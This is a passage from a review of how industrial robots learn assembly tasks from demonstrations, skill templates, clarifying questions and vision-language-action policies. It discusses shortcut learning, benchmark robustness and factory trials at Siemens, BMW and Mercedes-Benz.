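In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer tested a less structured approach on plugging in car connectors. They trained a neural network on up to 300 demonstrations, recorded by steering a UR5e arm with a 3D mouse. The network took in images from a fixed camera and readings from a force sensor, and it produced target forces instead of positions. It was not given coordinate frames or the connector's location.

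The robot succeeded in 92.8% of attempts across five connector types, with starting positions that varied by up to 20 mm, compared with 76.7% for the team's earlier rule-based search. Recording 300 demonstrations took 68 minutes, and each new connector needed its own set. Bosch used only two to four demonstrations, but this robot could find a socket without being given its position. The researchers also arranged the variation in starting positions themselves, spacing them evenly on a grid.

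Even with force recorded, the robot often touched the socket and then stopped when the network saw only the current moment. Kernbach and colleagues suggest that the operators' searching movements in opposite directions had averaged out to zero. Giving the network the last half second of images and forces largely solved this. They also found that the networks that predicted the demonstrated forces most accurately did not always insert the most connectors. They attribute this to rare moments, such as a jam, that cause failures but hardly affect the average error.

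Their success rate for the car-door connector excludes the final push that makes electrical contact, the kind of push that Bosch's motion-only robot failed to make. An attempt counted as successful at about 80% of the full depth, because the gripper's fingers would have hit the door if they had gone further. The team left the rest to a separate force-controlled routine. Even with that push excluded, Kernbach and colleagues judge the method too unreliable for industrial use and recommend it as a starting point for further training by trial and error.

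Other recent experiments support the value of measuring touch. In *PredTac*, Fan and Guo (2026) trained policies to insert a USB plug, pull out a barbed part and turn a valve. The robot succeeded in 21.1% of attempts with vision alone and 72.2% with touch sensors. A third version, which estimated touch from the camera and the robot's own state, reached 70.0% and needed touch sensors only to train the estimator. In *TacPAC* (2026), only systems that combined touch with predictions of what would happen next ever inserted an expansion card.

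Some manufacturers have robots learn how to apply force by trial and error instead of from a demonstration. Gear Technology's *Perceive Understand Perform* (2026) reports that software using force feedback and reinforcement learning lets robots at Schaeffler, a German parts maker, adapt to a new batch in an hour. The article gives no success rate to compare with Bosch's.

Bosch now plans to collect demonstrations on a much larger scale. According to IAA Mobility's *Bosch and Neura Robotics aim to scale humanoid AI robots*, its factory workers will wear sensor suits that record their movements, surroundings and workflows to help train humanoid robots. The listed data do not include contact force, which *FACT* (2026) notes is also missing from most datasets of people handling objects. To help fill that gap, the *FACT* researchers collected about 2,000 hours of human demonstrations with touch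 sensing. If Bosch's suits record only how workers move, the circuit board will pose the same problem again, even with many more demonstrations.

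## Asking the person what matters: waypoints, skill templates and questions

An operator using an ordinary cobot to press a circuit board onto its pins can type in the force instead of demonstrating it. She guides the arm to a few poses and enters the rest as settings, so the robot has little to infer. The result then depends on whether she knows the right values and whether the interface lets her enter them.

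### Entering what a waypoint leaves out

*Hiding task-oriented programming complexity* (Villagrossi, Delledonne and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine on the touch-screen pendant of a UR10e, a cobot made by Universal Robots. The operator saves waypoints for the start and end of each move and for any detour around an obstacle, and also chooses a speed and a type of move. In a joint move, each motor turns directly to its final angle and the tool follows a curve. In a linear move, the tool travels in a straight line, which matters when a part has to enter a fixture without touching the rim.

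Contact requires more settings. The documentation for *URScript*, Universal Robots' programming language, includes an example command for pressing on something. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Setting | Value in the example | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reference frame | The tool | Reference |
| Directions in which the arm gives way | Only along the tool's own axis | Unseen quantity |
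| Force | 10 newtons along that axis | Unseen quantity |
| Permitted deviation | 100 mm in the two sideways directions | Tolerance |

The choice of frame determines which way the arm presses. In the tool's frame, it presses in whatever direction the gripper points, so if the operator tilted the gripper by 10 degrees when she saved the pose, the 10 newtons include about 1.7 newtons sideways. In the base's frame, she could direct all the force straight down, but that would be wrong for a board on a sloping fixture. She also can't copy the example's tolerance of 100 mm, which is far too loose for a fixture where a one-millimetre error may jam the part.

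Some software add-ons bundle such settings into ready-made steps. Robotiq's *Force Copilot Instruction Manual* (2019) describes one for Universal Robots arms. The software has a step for finding a surface, insertion steps that search in a spiral, by rotation or in a straight line, and a force-control step with its own reference frame. It also records paths, so an operator can demonstrate one part of a job and specify another.

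For the conveyor job, she might program the robot to lower the part until it touches the fixture, then search in a spiral for the opening. She still has to decide what happens if the search fails. The robot could stop and call her, put the part aside, or lift it and start again. A program has a place for this decision, though she can leave it empty, while a recording of a successful insertion has none.

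### Skill templates

Entering every setting for every move is slow, and many jobs need the same ones. A skill template is a ready-made routine, such as "pick" or "insert", with named parameters that the user fills in. Villagrossi and colleagues give the example of a short program for assembling a shaft. One instruction places a bearing so that the shaft fits its hole and its underside rests against the shaft's lip. Another screws on a nut to a given torque. The program specifies how the parts fit together and the torque, but not how the arm should move.

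Their own interface is simpler and has three actions: pick, place and go to. A pick needs an approach pose, a grasping pose and a closing force for the gripper. The user still guides the arm to record the poses, but a planner finds a path between them that avoids the obstacles in its model of the workspace. The user can also group similar objects into a type and teach the grasp once for all of them.

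Villagrossi and colleagues compared this interface with the UR10e's pendant in two experiments. In the first, 17 people, mostly students, programmed the robot to sort ten cubes and cylinders into two boxes. Eight used the pendant and nine used templates. In the second, four machine operators and supervisors and one engineer used both interfaces on the shop floor of an engineering company. They programmed the robot to take two objects out of a cramped box, then changed where it put them down.

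| Time with templates, compared with the pendant | Sorting ten objects | Emptying the box |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the interface | 44.9% longer | 43.7% longer |
| Programming | 51.7% shorter | 15.2% shorter |
| Changing the program | – | 26.1% shorter |

The saving was large because template users taught only one grasp and one release for each of two shapes, while pendant users taught positions for every object. With only two objects, most of the advantage disappeared, and a 15% difference among five people could easily be chance. The groups in the sorting experiment were also uneven. The template group included a software developer, a software engineer and a researcher listed in the study's table as an expert in industrial robots, although the study describes its participants as non-experts. A substantial saving is still plausible, because anyone would need longer to teach ten grasps than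 two.

Everyone in the study learned the template interface in less than an hour, which is encouraging for small firms. But someone had already done the difficult part, deciding which parameters a pick or a place needs. A "place" template with no force setting would leave Bosch's circuit board as loose as the motion-only model did, however carefully the operator filled in the other settings. Adding an action still takes an expert developer. Villagrossi and colleagues argue that industry needs only a limited number of actions, which is probably true of loading machines but less so of fitting parts together.

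Templates can also let people specify a tolerance without giving a number. In *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (Iovino, Doğan and colleagues, 2022), the teacher guides an ABB YuMi to a pose and chooses an action. "Place" requires the object to end up within 3 cm of its target, while "drop" allows a radius of 10 cm. The movements for dropping a part into a scrap bin and placing it in a tray might be almost the same, but the teacher's choice of action sets the tolerance.

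### Showing the robot what to look for

A template for picking up an object is useful only if the robot can find the object. *Programming by Demonstration with User-Specified Perceptual Landmarks* (Huang and Cakmak, 2016) lets the user define what the robot should look for. In a 3D point cloud from a depth camera, she draws a box around a landmark, such as a drawer handle or the rim of a bowl. She then guides the robot's arms through the task. The system attaches each saved pose to a nearby landmark, or to the robot's base if none is close enough, and the user can change the attachment on a screen.

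The empty space in the box also affects what it matches. A box around the corner of a chair's backrest matches only top left corners if it includes empty space above and to the left, but it matches any stretch of the top edge if the empty space is only above. The user decides which places should count as the same by resizing the box.

In a new scene, the software tries the landmark at many random positions, adjusts each for the best fit, and accepts a match if the average distance between the landmark's points and the scene's is below 5.5 mm. A PR2 robot attempted six tasks in five new scenes each and succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials, including one in which someone had to steady a wall mount. It also correctly did nothing when the landmark was missing, for example when a shelf held cups but no bowls.

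Even when a person draws a box around the right object, the robot may still confuse it with something else. The software matched a ball to the cap of a detergent bottle and the corner of a chair to the corner of a whiteboard. When it searched every scene for every landmark, 25 to 35% of its matches were wrong, depending on the setting. When it searched only for landmarks that belonged in the scene, all its matches were correct, but in cluttered scenes it found only 60% of those landmarks. Factory staff usually know what should be on the bench, so the restricted search is the fairer test.

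Huang and Cakmak acknowledge that users need to understand the search algorithm to choose distinctive landmarks. Five people tried the interface and all made usable landmarks, taking 71 seconds each on average. But all five had at least two years of programming experience, so the test is weak evidence of how machine operators would do.

### Adding loops and branches to a recording

A person can also supply the conditions that a single recording leaves out. In *Sensor-based loops and branches for playback-programmed robot systems*, Riedl, Orendt and Henrich (2017) display a recorded motion as a timeline. The user marks a section to repeat, or a point where the robot should choose between several recordings. A photograph taken during programming serves as the condition. For example, the camera takes a picture of a red block at the pick-up point, and the robot later repeats the section as long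 as a new picture looks similar.

The arm has to stand still while the camera takes each picture, so the software allows loops to begin and end only where the recorded speed is zero. It also adds a movement from the end of the loop back to the start, because nobody demonstrated one. At a branch, the robot plays the recording whose reference picture best matches the current view. If no picture is similar enough, it plays a default recording, or skips the branch if the user has not provided one. Skipping the branch could be harmful if the following steps depend on the gripper holding a part.

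Twenty people aged 20 to 36, half of whom had never worked with a robot, programmed a simple transfer, a loop that stopped at a green block, and a three-way branch based on colour. The overall system scored 92.3% for effectiveness and its screen interface scored 70%. Results were weakest on loops and branches, so people could express conditions like these, but not always easily.

However, a reference photograph is also an example, so it underspecifies the task just as a demonstration does. A picture of a red block at the pick-up point doesn't show whether the robot should continue for any block, for anything red, or only for a block in exactly that position. The programmers of the comparison function made that choice. The interface also doesn't suggest which branches a job needs, so a user who has never seen a part jam probably won't photograph a jammed part and record a recovery.

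### Robots that ask questions

The robot can sometimes raise something the person hasn't thought of. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question. In a *label* question, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a *demonstration* question, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a *feature* question, it asks directly about some property of the task.

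The robot could use any of three kinds of question to settle whether the gripper should follow the part or go to a fixed distance from the bin. It could reach for a part at 80 cm and ask if that was correct, ask for a demonstration with the part at 80 cm, or ask whether the distance to the bin matters. The last question is the most direct, but the robot can ask it only if someone has included that distance among the features it can ask about.

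To see what people ask, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 participants two videos of each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured circles according to hidden rules. Participants had to ask at least three questions per task, but each asked about 41 in total over roughly 25 minutes. Feature questions made up 82%, label questions 14% and demonstration questions 4%. Only 28% of the feature questions were about whether something mattered at all. The rest were about which values were allowed, for instance whether the top circle had to be green. These human learners therefore asked mostly about tolerance, which robots usually estimate from the spread of the demonstrations.

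In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Chose it as smartest | Chose it as easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
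| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Feature | "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The preference for feature questions as the smartest was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not. Each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the questions. The researchers also wrote the questions in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could choose good ones itself.

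In one label question, Simon poured cereal acceptably from a direction that none of the 18 people had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to guide there. More demonstrations might not have shown that this direction worked.

Iovino and colleagues built a system that asks questions while the robot works instead of during teaching. The teacher demonstrates a task three times with the objects in different places, and software infers each action's reference frame from how closely the recorded poses cluster. The software then builds a *behavior tree*, a program of actions and checks that the robot runs through repeatedly so it can respond when a check fails. If the robot learned to put a banana in a bowl and now sees two bananas, the check fails. The robot then asks yes/no questions about position to find out which banana the person means, such as whether it is the one to the left of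 the bowl.

A full round takes about 30 seconds. Four ABB employees who didn't know the system tried it from demonstration to execution, and three succeeded. The fourth attempt failed because the software did not detect an object. This is only a proof of concept. The system also recognizes ambiguity only when the scene contains several objects of the same type. A single part that always lay 50 cm from the bin during teaching would prompt no question, even though the robot might have learned the wrong reference.

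### When a question is worth the interruption

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) found that people considered a robot that asked questions more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach than one that only received examples. But a constant stream of questions annoyed them, according to the summary of that work in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

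A simple calculation shows when a question pays. Let *p* be the probability that the robot would choose the wrong rule without asking, and *q* the probability that it would still choose wrongly after hearing the answer. If an error costs *L* and an interruption costs *c*, not asking costs *pL* on average and asking costs *c* + *qL*. The robot should therefore ask when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

Simon's feature questions took 17 seconds, including the answer. A production worker would also have to leave what she was doing, so suppose that each interruption takes one minute, that one answer in ten leads to the wrong rule, and that a failed grasp stops the line for five minutes.

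| Chance of error without asking | Cost of an error | Average saving from the answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 15% | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | Carry on |
| 15% | 50 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Ask |

The last row could represent a wrong rule that spoils ten grasps before anyone notices. One answer during teaching can cover a whole batch, so asking then is more worthwhile than asking again at every ambiguous scene. The formula also implies that if people are wrong as often as the robot (*p* = *q*), asking them is never worthwhile, however serious the errors are.

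In practice, *p* is the hard quantity to estimate. If the stop had held the part in place during teaching, a trigger based on the task-parameterized model's combined variance would not prompt a question, but one based on the distance between the two frames' predictions would. Someone has to build in each trigger, and it detects only the kind of ambiguity its designer had in mind.

### Combining an instruction with a demonstration

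A person can also state what matters before the robot asks. *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, by Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, lets users select the features the robot should use to classify the objects in a task. In more recent systems, the person gives an ordinary sentence and a language model works out the features from it.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a demonstration in which a Spot robot picks up an orange and brings it to someone. This could mean "fetch an object", "fetch an orange" or "give an orange to this person". If the user adds "bring me a fruit", it becomes clear that the kind of object matters, while the demonstration still conveys details that are hard to put into words, such as how fast to move.

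The method first uses software to convert the camera image into a list of objects and colours. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, then classifies each object type and colour as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. For "something that holds water", the model should keep pans, bowls and containers. Finally, the software produces an image containing only the relevant objects, and the robot learns its motion from demonstrations in these simplified images. In one version, a person checks the selection and can add or remove features before training.

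Peng and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, such as moving an object to a target, rotating it, or sweeping it past an obstacle, with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The language model chose features similar to those that people chose by hand, but much faster, and the robots coped better with misleading correlations and vague instructions. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a follow-up, attributes the method's ability to generalise to the language model's knowledge of which situations should count as alike. However, the simulator supplied perfect object labels and a program generated the demonstrations, so the experiments test how well a language model selects features, but not how well a camera would recognise the objects on a workbench.

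The instruction may also be ambiguous. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a person who guides a robot carrying a mug around a laptop and says only "Stay away". They give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask what would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, it returns all of them.

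A second model, GPT-4o, then marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. These include the positions and orientations of the gripper, the table, the laptop and the person. Setting the other numbers to zero would be risky, because the robot could never recover a feature that the model had left out by mistake. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training of the reward, the robot's score for good behaviour:

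*L*mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *mⱼ*) |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*)|.

Here *mⱼ* is 1 if number *j* is relevant and 0 if not, *r*(*s*) is the reward in situation *s*, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same situation with a random change to number *j*. If only the laptop matters, moving the person should leave the reward unchanged, and the penalty grows with any change in the reward. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual measure of how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask.

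In simulation and on a real Franka arm, the method performed up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining language with demonstrations and needed up to 4.7 times less data. For the simulations, the researchers generated 242 sets of preferences by making each of five features desirable, undesirable or irrelevant, and paired each motion with an instruction that matched its preferences. The simulations therefore didn't include teachers who are unsure what they want or who mention the wrong feature.

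Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path also assumes the person had a reason for every detour. If a worker lifts a part high out of habit or because the arm is awkward to guide, the language model will still look for an object she was avoiding, and may well pick one wrongly. Showing her the completed instruction and letting her correct it would be safer, but would add one more question.

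### When people give the wrong answer

All these methods assume that people know what matters and can express it. Some evidence suggests that they often can. In the study by Merker and colleagues, people could act on the neglected aim once the robot named it. Schäle and colleagues describe people typing in a contact force, which also suggests that they can express what matters.

Most of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants gave a plain yes or no, even when the true answer was more complicated. One said yes to a way of pouring cereal and later explained that it would work only with a full box. Another could not give a yes or no about pouring at different heights because the answer depended on the circumstances. A robot that accepts only yes or no would wrongly learn from the first participant that the method always works, so Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret replies such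 as "sometimes".

Several participants, none of them native English speakers, didn't understand a feature question until the experimenter repeated it. In earlier studies, people also ignored questions they thought were bad. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites work by Rosenthal and colleagues on making answers more accurate by adding context to the question or stating how uncertain the robot is. Gestures also help. Simon could ask about keeping the bottle at a certain angle by holding it at that angle, without mentioning axes or degrees. In the first experiment, people pointed at something, handled it or gestured in 59% of their feature questions.

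None of these experiments measured how often the answers were right. Cakmak and Thomaz did not connect the answers to a learning method, so they could not test whether a robot that asked feature questions would have performed better. The one-in-ten error rate in the calculation above is a guess, and the true rate probably differs a lot depending on what the demonstration left out. A machine operator can almost certainly say which part she was reaching for, but she is less likely to know how many newtons it takes to seat a circuit board, since she judges that by feel.

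A person can confidently name the wrong reference, because people describe positions by whatever object is easiest to name. A worker who places a spacer at a set distance from the fixture may tell the robot to put it "next to the part". That instruction fits every demonstration, so a language model checking it against them would find no conflict.

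## Large robot policies trained on many demonstrations

Nobody has to name the reference for a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Its developers train it on thousands or even millions of demonstrations without attaching a frame to any object or listing the features that matter. What the policy treats as relevant depends on those demonstrations, its earlier training on other data, and the instruction.

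### Predicting the operator's next movement

Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings from many robots. One widely used collection of these recordings, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes (Xing, Luo and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025). A factory can then *fine-tune* the policy by training it a little more on demonstrations of a particular job.

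During robot training, the network receives the camera images *oₜ* at moment *t*, the instruction *l* and often the arm's reported pose *sₜ*. From these it predicts the action *aₜ* that the operator took. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to maximise

Σₜ log *p*(*aₜ* | *oₜ*, *sₜ*, *l*; *θ*),

the total log-probability of the demonstrated actions.

The training formula has no term for the part, fixture or tolerance. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the operator's movement, whether it comes from the part's position or from a shadow that happened to move with the part. If both predict equally well, the demonstrations give no basis for choosing between them. What the network relies on then depends on its pretraining, its design and how easy each pattern is to learn, and nobody records it.

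### When the camera position gives the task away

Xing and colleagues deliberately produced this problem on a real PIPER arm. They fine-tuned π0, a pretrained policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on two sets of demonstrations. One set showed a task with one object, filmed from camera position A, and the other showed a task with a different object, filmed from position B. They then gave the policy the instruction for the second task with the camera at position A.

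The arm often carried out the first task instead. It succeeded in only 20% of these swapped tests and scored 0.6 on a measure of how strongly it followed the camera position, where 0 means not at all. In the demonstrations, the camera position and the instruction had each predicted the right task every time.

Researchers call reliance on such an accompanying feature *shortcut learning*. They also call this kind of error *causal confusion*, because the policy treats something that merely accompanied the operator's action as the cause of that action. The operator chose the object because of the instruction and would have chosen it wherever the camera was.

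Xing and colleagues express the risk as a number. Let *u* be what matters to the task, such as the object, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera position. The entropy *H* measures in bits how much each one varies, and the mutual information *I*(*u*, *v*) is how many bits one reveals about the other. The strength of the false association is

2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)).

For two equally large sets of demonstrations with no objects or camera positions in common, the association equals 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total of the within-set entropies of *u* and *v* across both sets. With one object and one camera position per set, *C* is 0 and the association is 1, its maximum. With four objects and four camera positions per set, all equally common, *C* is 8 and the association is 1/3.

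That fall is less reassuring than it looks, because the mutual information is still one bit. From any camera position in the first set, the policy can rule out every object in the second set, and only an overlap between the sets removes this clue.

The researchers therefore added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions. Success in the swapped tests rose from 20% to 75%, and the shortcut score fell to 0. Demonstrations filmed from position A now showed the arm handling either the first object or the third, so the camera position was no longer enough to predict the action. When the researchers instead used software to generate images of each set from the other camera's position, success rose to 55%. The rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts.

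The extra demonstrations did not exclude every wrong rule. A policy that followed the instruction for the third object and went by the camera position in all other cases would also have fit the data. In most tests, the policy behaved as if it had learned the simpler rule of following the instruction. The demonstrations fit both rules, so the network's inductive bias apparently led it to the correct one in this case.

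More variety can also make a policy perform worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. A smaller policy's success rate on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero. A factory that films ten workstations from ten different angles, with one job at each, would collect data with the same flaw.

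### Changing one thing at a time

These policies are often tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm handles objects on a table, and the best ones succeed in well over 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates for four of those policies and five of the factors.

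| Policy | Nothing changed | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Wording of instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large. The camera might turn by 2 degrees or move by up to 75 degrees around the scene, and a technician would notice a 75-degree move. The layout results are harder to excuse. Extra objects on the table did little harm to several policies, but moving the target object caused a significant drop in performance. Fei and colleagues infer that the policies may have memorised where the targets lay, which would mean they had learned the wrong reference,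 in the sense used for the conveyor job.

The instruction often had little effect on what the policies did. When the researchers replaced it with blank text, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, and its success dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in view, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original target. Each training scene had implied its task, so the policies could do well in training without using the instruction.

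Engineers' choice of cameras affects such results. When the main camera was moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view changes little when the main camera shifts. Adding it had an effect similar to instructing the policy to use the area around the gripper, although the policy received no such instruction.

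Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept the tasks the same and varied 11 properties of the robot's setup, including the camera's mount, its calibration relative to the arm, the control rate and the wear on the gripper's pads, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine policies in 881,500 simulated attempts. Average success for the eight policies that completed all the tests fell from 93.2% with the original setup to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

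At the middle level, moving the main camera reduced success to 44.8%, while adding noise to the arm's reported pose had no effect. The policies were probably locating the arm by sight. When Cui and colleagues fed similar noise to the controller, so that the arm actually moved to the wrong place, a 2 cm error cut one policy's success from 96% to 47%.

Both benchmarks simulate a single type of robot arm, and developers fine-tune most of these policies on a narrow set of LIBERO demonstrations. A policy with more varied training might hold up better. But results on real arms are uneven too. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several policies on an inexpensive arm, with 20 attempts per task. All of them moved a pen in 70 to 95% of attempts, but none sorted objects by colour in more than 10%.

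### What reduced the failures

Training on varied demonstrations helped policies handle the kinds of variation in the data, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations that included the kinds of changes they had tested. Its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose.

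Cui and colleagues later tested the same retrained policy themselves. With the camera moved, it succeeded in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 59.0% for the standard version. Its extra demonstrations did not help when there was an error in the calibration between camera and arm, which leaves the images unchanged (66.3% against 67.3%). That error barely affected X-VLA, which succeeded in 96.8% of attempts compared with 97.6% normally. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the way X-VLA controls the arm. It commands a target pose, so its next command can correct what the last one missed, whereas many policies command a small movement from wherever the arm is, which lets errors accumulate.

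The robot maker Figure claims a larger gain from varied data. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports the company's own measurements from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The results suggest that training on broad data can help robots work in new places, although a robot that fails 44% of the time would be of little use on a production line.

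Better instructions can help without any further training. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) used a separate system to choose the wording of the instruction before each attempt. π0.5, the successor to π0, then controlled a real arm to stand a white object upright in a green tray. Successes rose from 79 (53%) to 118 (79%) out of 150 attempts, with the policy, cameras and success criterion unchanged. The gain was at least 22 percentage points even when no other object was on the table, so the new wording did more than identify the right object. It is not obvious why the wording helped, so an operator whose reasonable instruction fails would have trouble working out which word to change.

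Correction is the least tested of the three remedies. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens tried it at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. One robot arm had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box. A second arm then pressed the contents down so the box could close flat. Operators steered the arms with motion tracking and recorded 2,535 episodes (about ten hours) to fine-tune π0.5.

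The team began with easy piles and removed the simplifications one by one. Between rounds, it watched the policy fail and recorded 242 episodes of recovery from failed grasps, multi-bag pickups and poor placement. From these episodes, the policy can learn conditions that successful demonstrations leave out. But operators had to steer the robot into each failed state first, and the team acknowledges that these states may differ from those the policy reaches by itself. It recommends letting a person take over as soon as the policy fails. It did not measure how much the recovery episodes helped.

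The team does not state the final success rate, which fell short of expectations, but the reported errors give an upper bound. Each of the last two trials started with a pile of 30 bags. The shares of errors by type include 7.7% and 23%, which are possible only with at least 13 failures per trial. The robot therefore packed at most 17 of 30 bags, or 57%.

### Learned policies in factories in late 2026

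Car manufacturers have put humanoid robots to work loading and sorting parts. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the longest trial in the table below. Сергеев's *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (2026) describes the next model's job at the same plant. The figures for the Mercedes-Benz plants come from Google DeepMind, as reported in 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). None of the numbers was measured independently.

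| Site | Task | Duration | Result | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Erlangen | Packing accessory bags | About two weeks on site | At most 57%, calculated from the failures | Siemens |
| BMW, Spartanburg (Figure 02) | Loading sheet metal for welding | 11 months | Over 90,000 parts, no success rate | Figure |
| BMW, Spartanburg (Figure 03) | Sorting parts into carts in sequence | In use by June 2026 | None given | – |
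| Mercedes-Benz, Kecskemét and Sindelfingen (Apollo 2) | Picking metal brackets from bins and sorting them | Not disclosed | 96% success | Google DeepMind |

At BMW, a Figure robot had to place three parts on a welding fixture to within 5 mm. Figure set targets of more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but didn't publish the results against them. It did report totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles averaging 150 seconds each, while the line required 84 seconds. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, so the totals don't show whether the robots kept up.

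Assembly Magazine (2025) gives the same totals and adds that two robots shared the work. Figure also does not specify how much of the control the robots learned from demonstrations and how much engineers programmed. The deployment is therefore good evidence that a humanoid can keep working through months of factory shifts, but much weaker evidence about learned policies.

The Mercedes-Benz trial is better evidence about learning, because *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the model that moved the arms and hands as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. A second model tracked the order of the work, so DeepMind did not leave the sequence to the policy alone. 凤凰网 points out that the company disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the cycle time. The 96% success rate also depends on what counts as a success. If it applies to each bracket and a container needs 20,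 only 44% of containers would be filled without an error.

Success rates in DeepMind's laboratory tests vary widely by task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. The earlier model never managed to close the lid. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for the preceding Gemini Robotics 2 of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. Both tasks involve the same tool and object, yet a buyer could not predict the second rate from the first.

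Most of these projects are still trials. BMW was extending its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig in June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Siemens' newer project, robots that unpack deliveries, is still under development, according to Daws (2026) in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*. People also remain faster than the new machines, judging by the title of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

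### Assumptions that an engineer cannot look up

Supporters of large policies expect scale and pretraining to supply what demonstrations leave out. Some evidence supports this. Xing and colleagues' policy followed the sensible rule when its data also allowed a perverse one, and newer policies are less fragile than those of 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% overall success on Fei and colleagues' benchmark for a policy with no training on the benchmark's variations, compared with 53.6% for π0 a year earlier. The newer policy still scores lowest on variations in the camera and the starting pose, at 65.7% and 60.8%, but π0 scored only 13.8% and 6.0% on these.

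The objection is that these policies still contain assumptions that nobody can read. In a task-parameterized model, an engineer can see that the part's frame has 99% of the weight at the grasp. A vision-language-action policy has no such number to check, which is why Rozo and colleagues at Bosch preferred separate modules. Xing and colleagues saw three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment pick up a Coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from a different part of the dataset. They showed that the policies took shortcuts but did not identify which features of the dataset the policies relied on.

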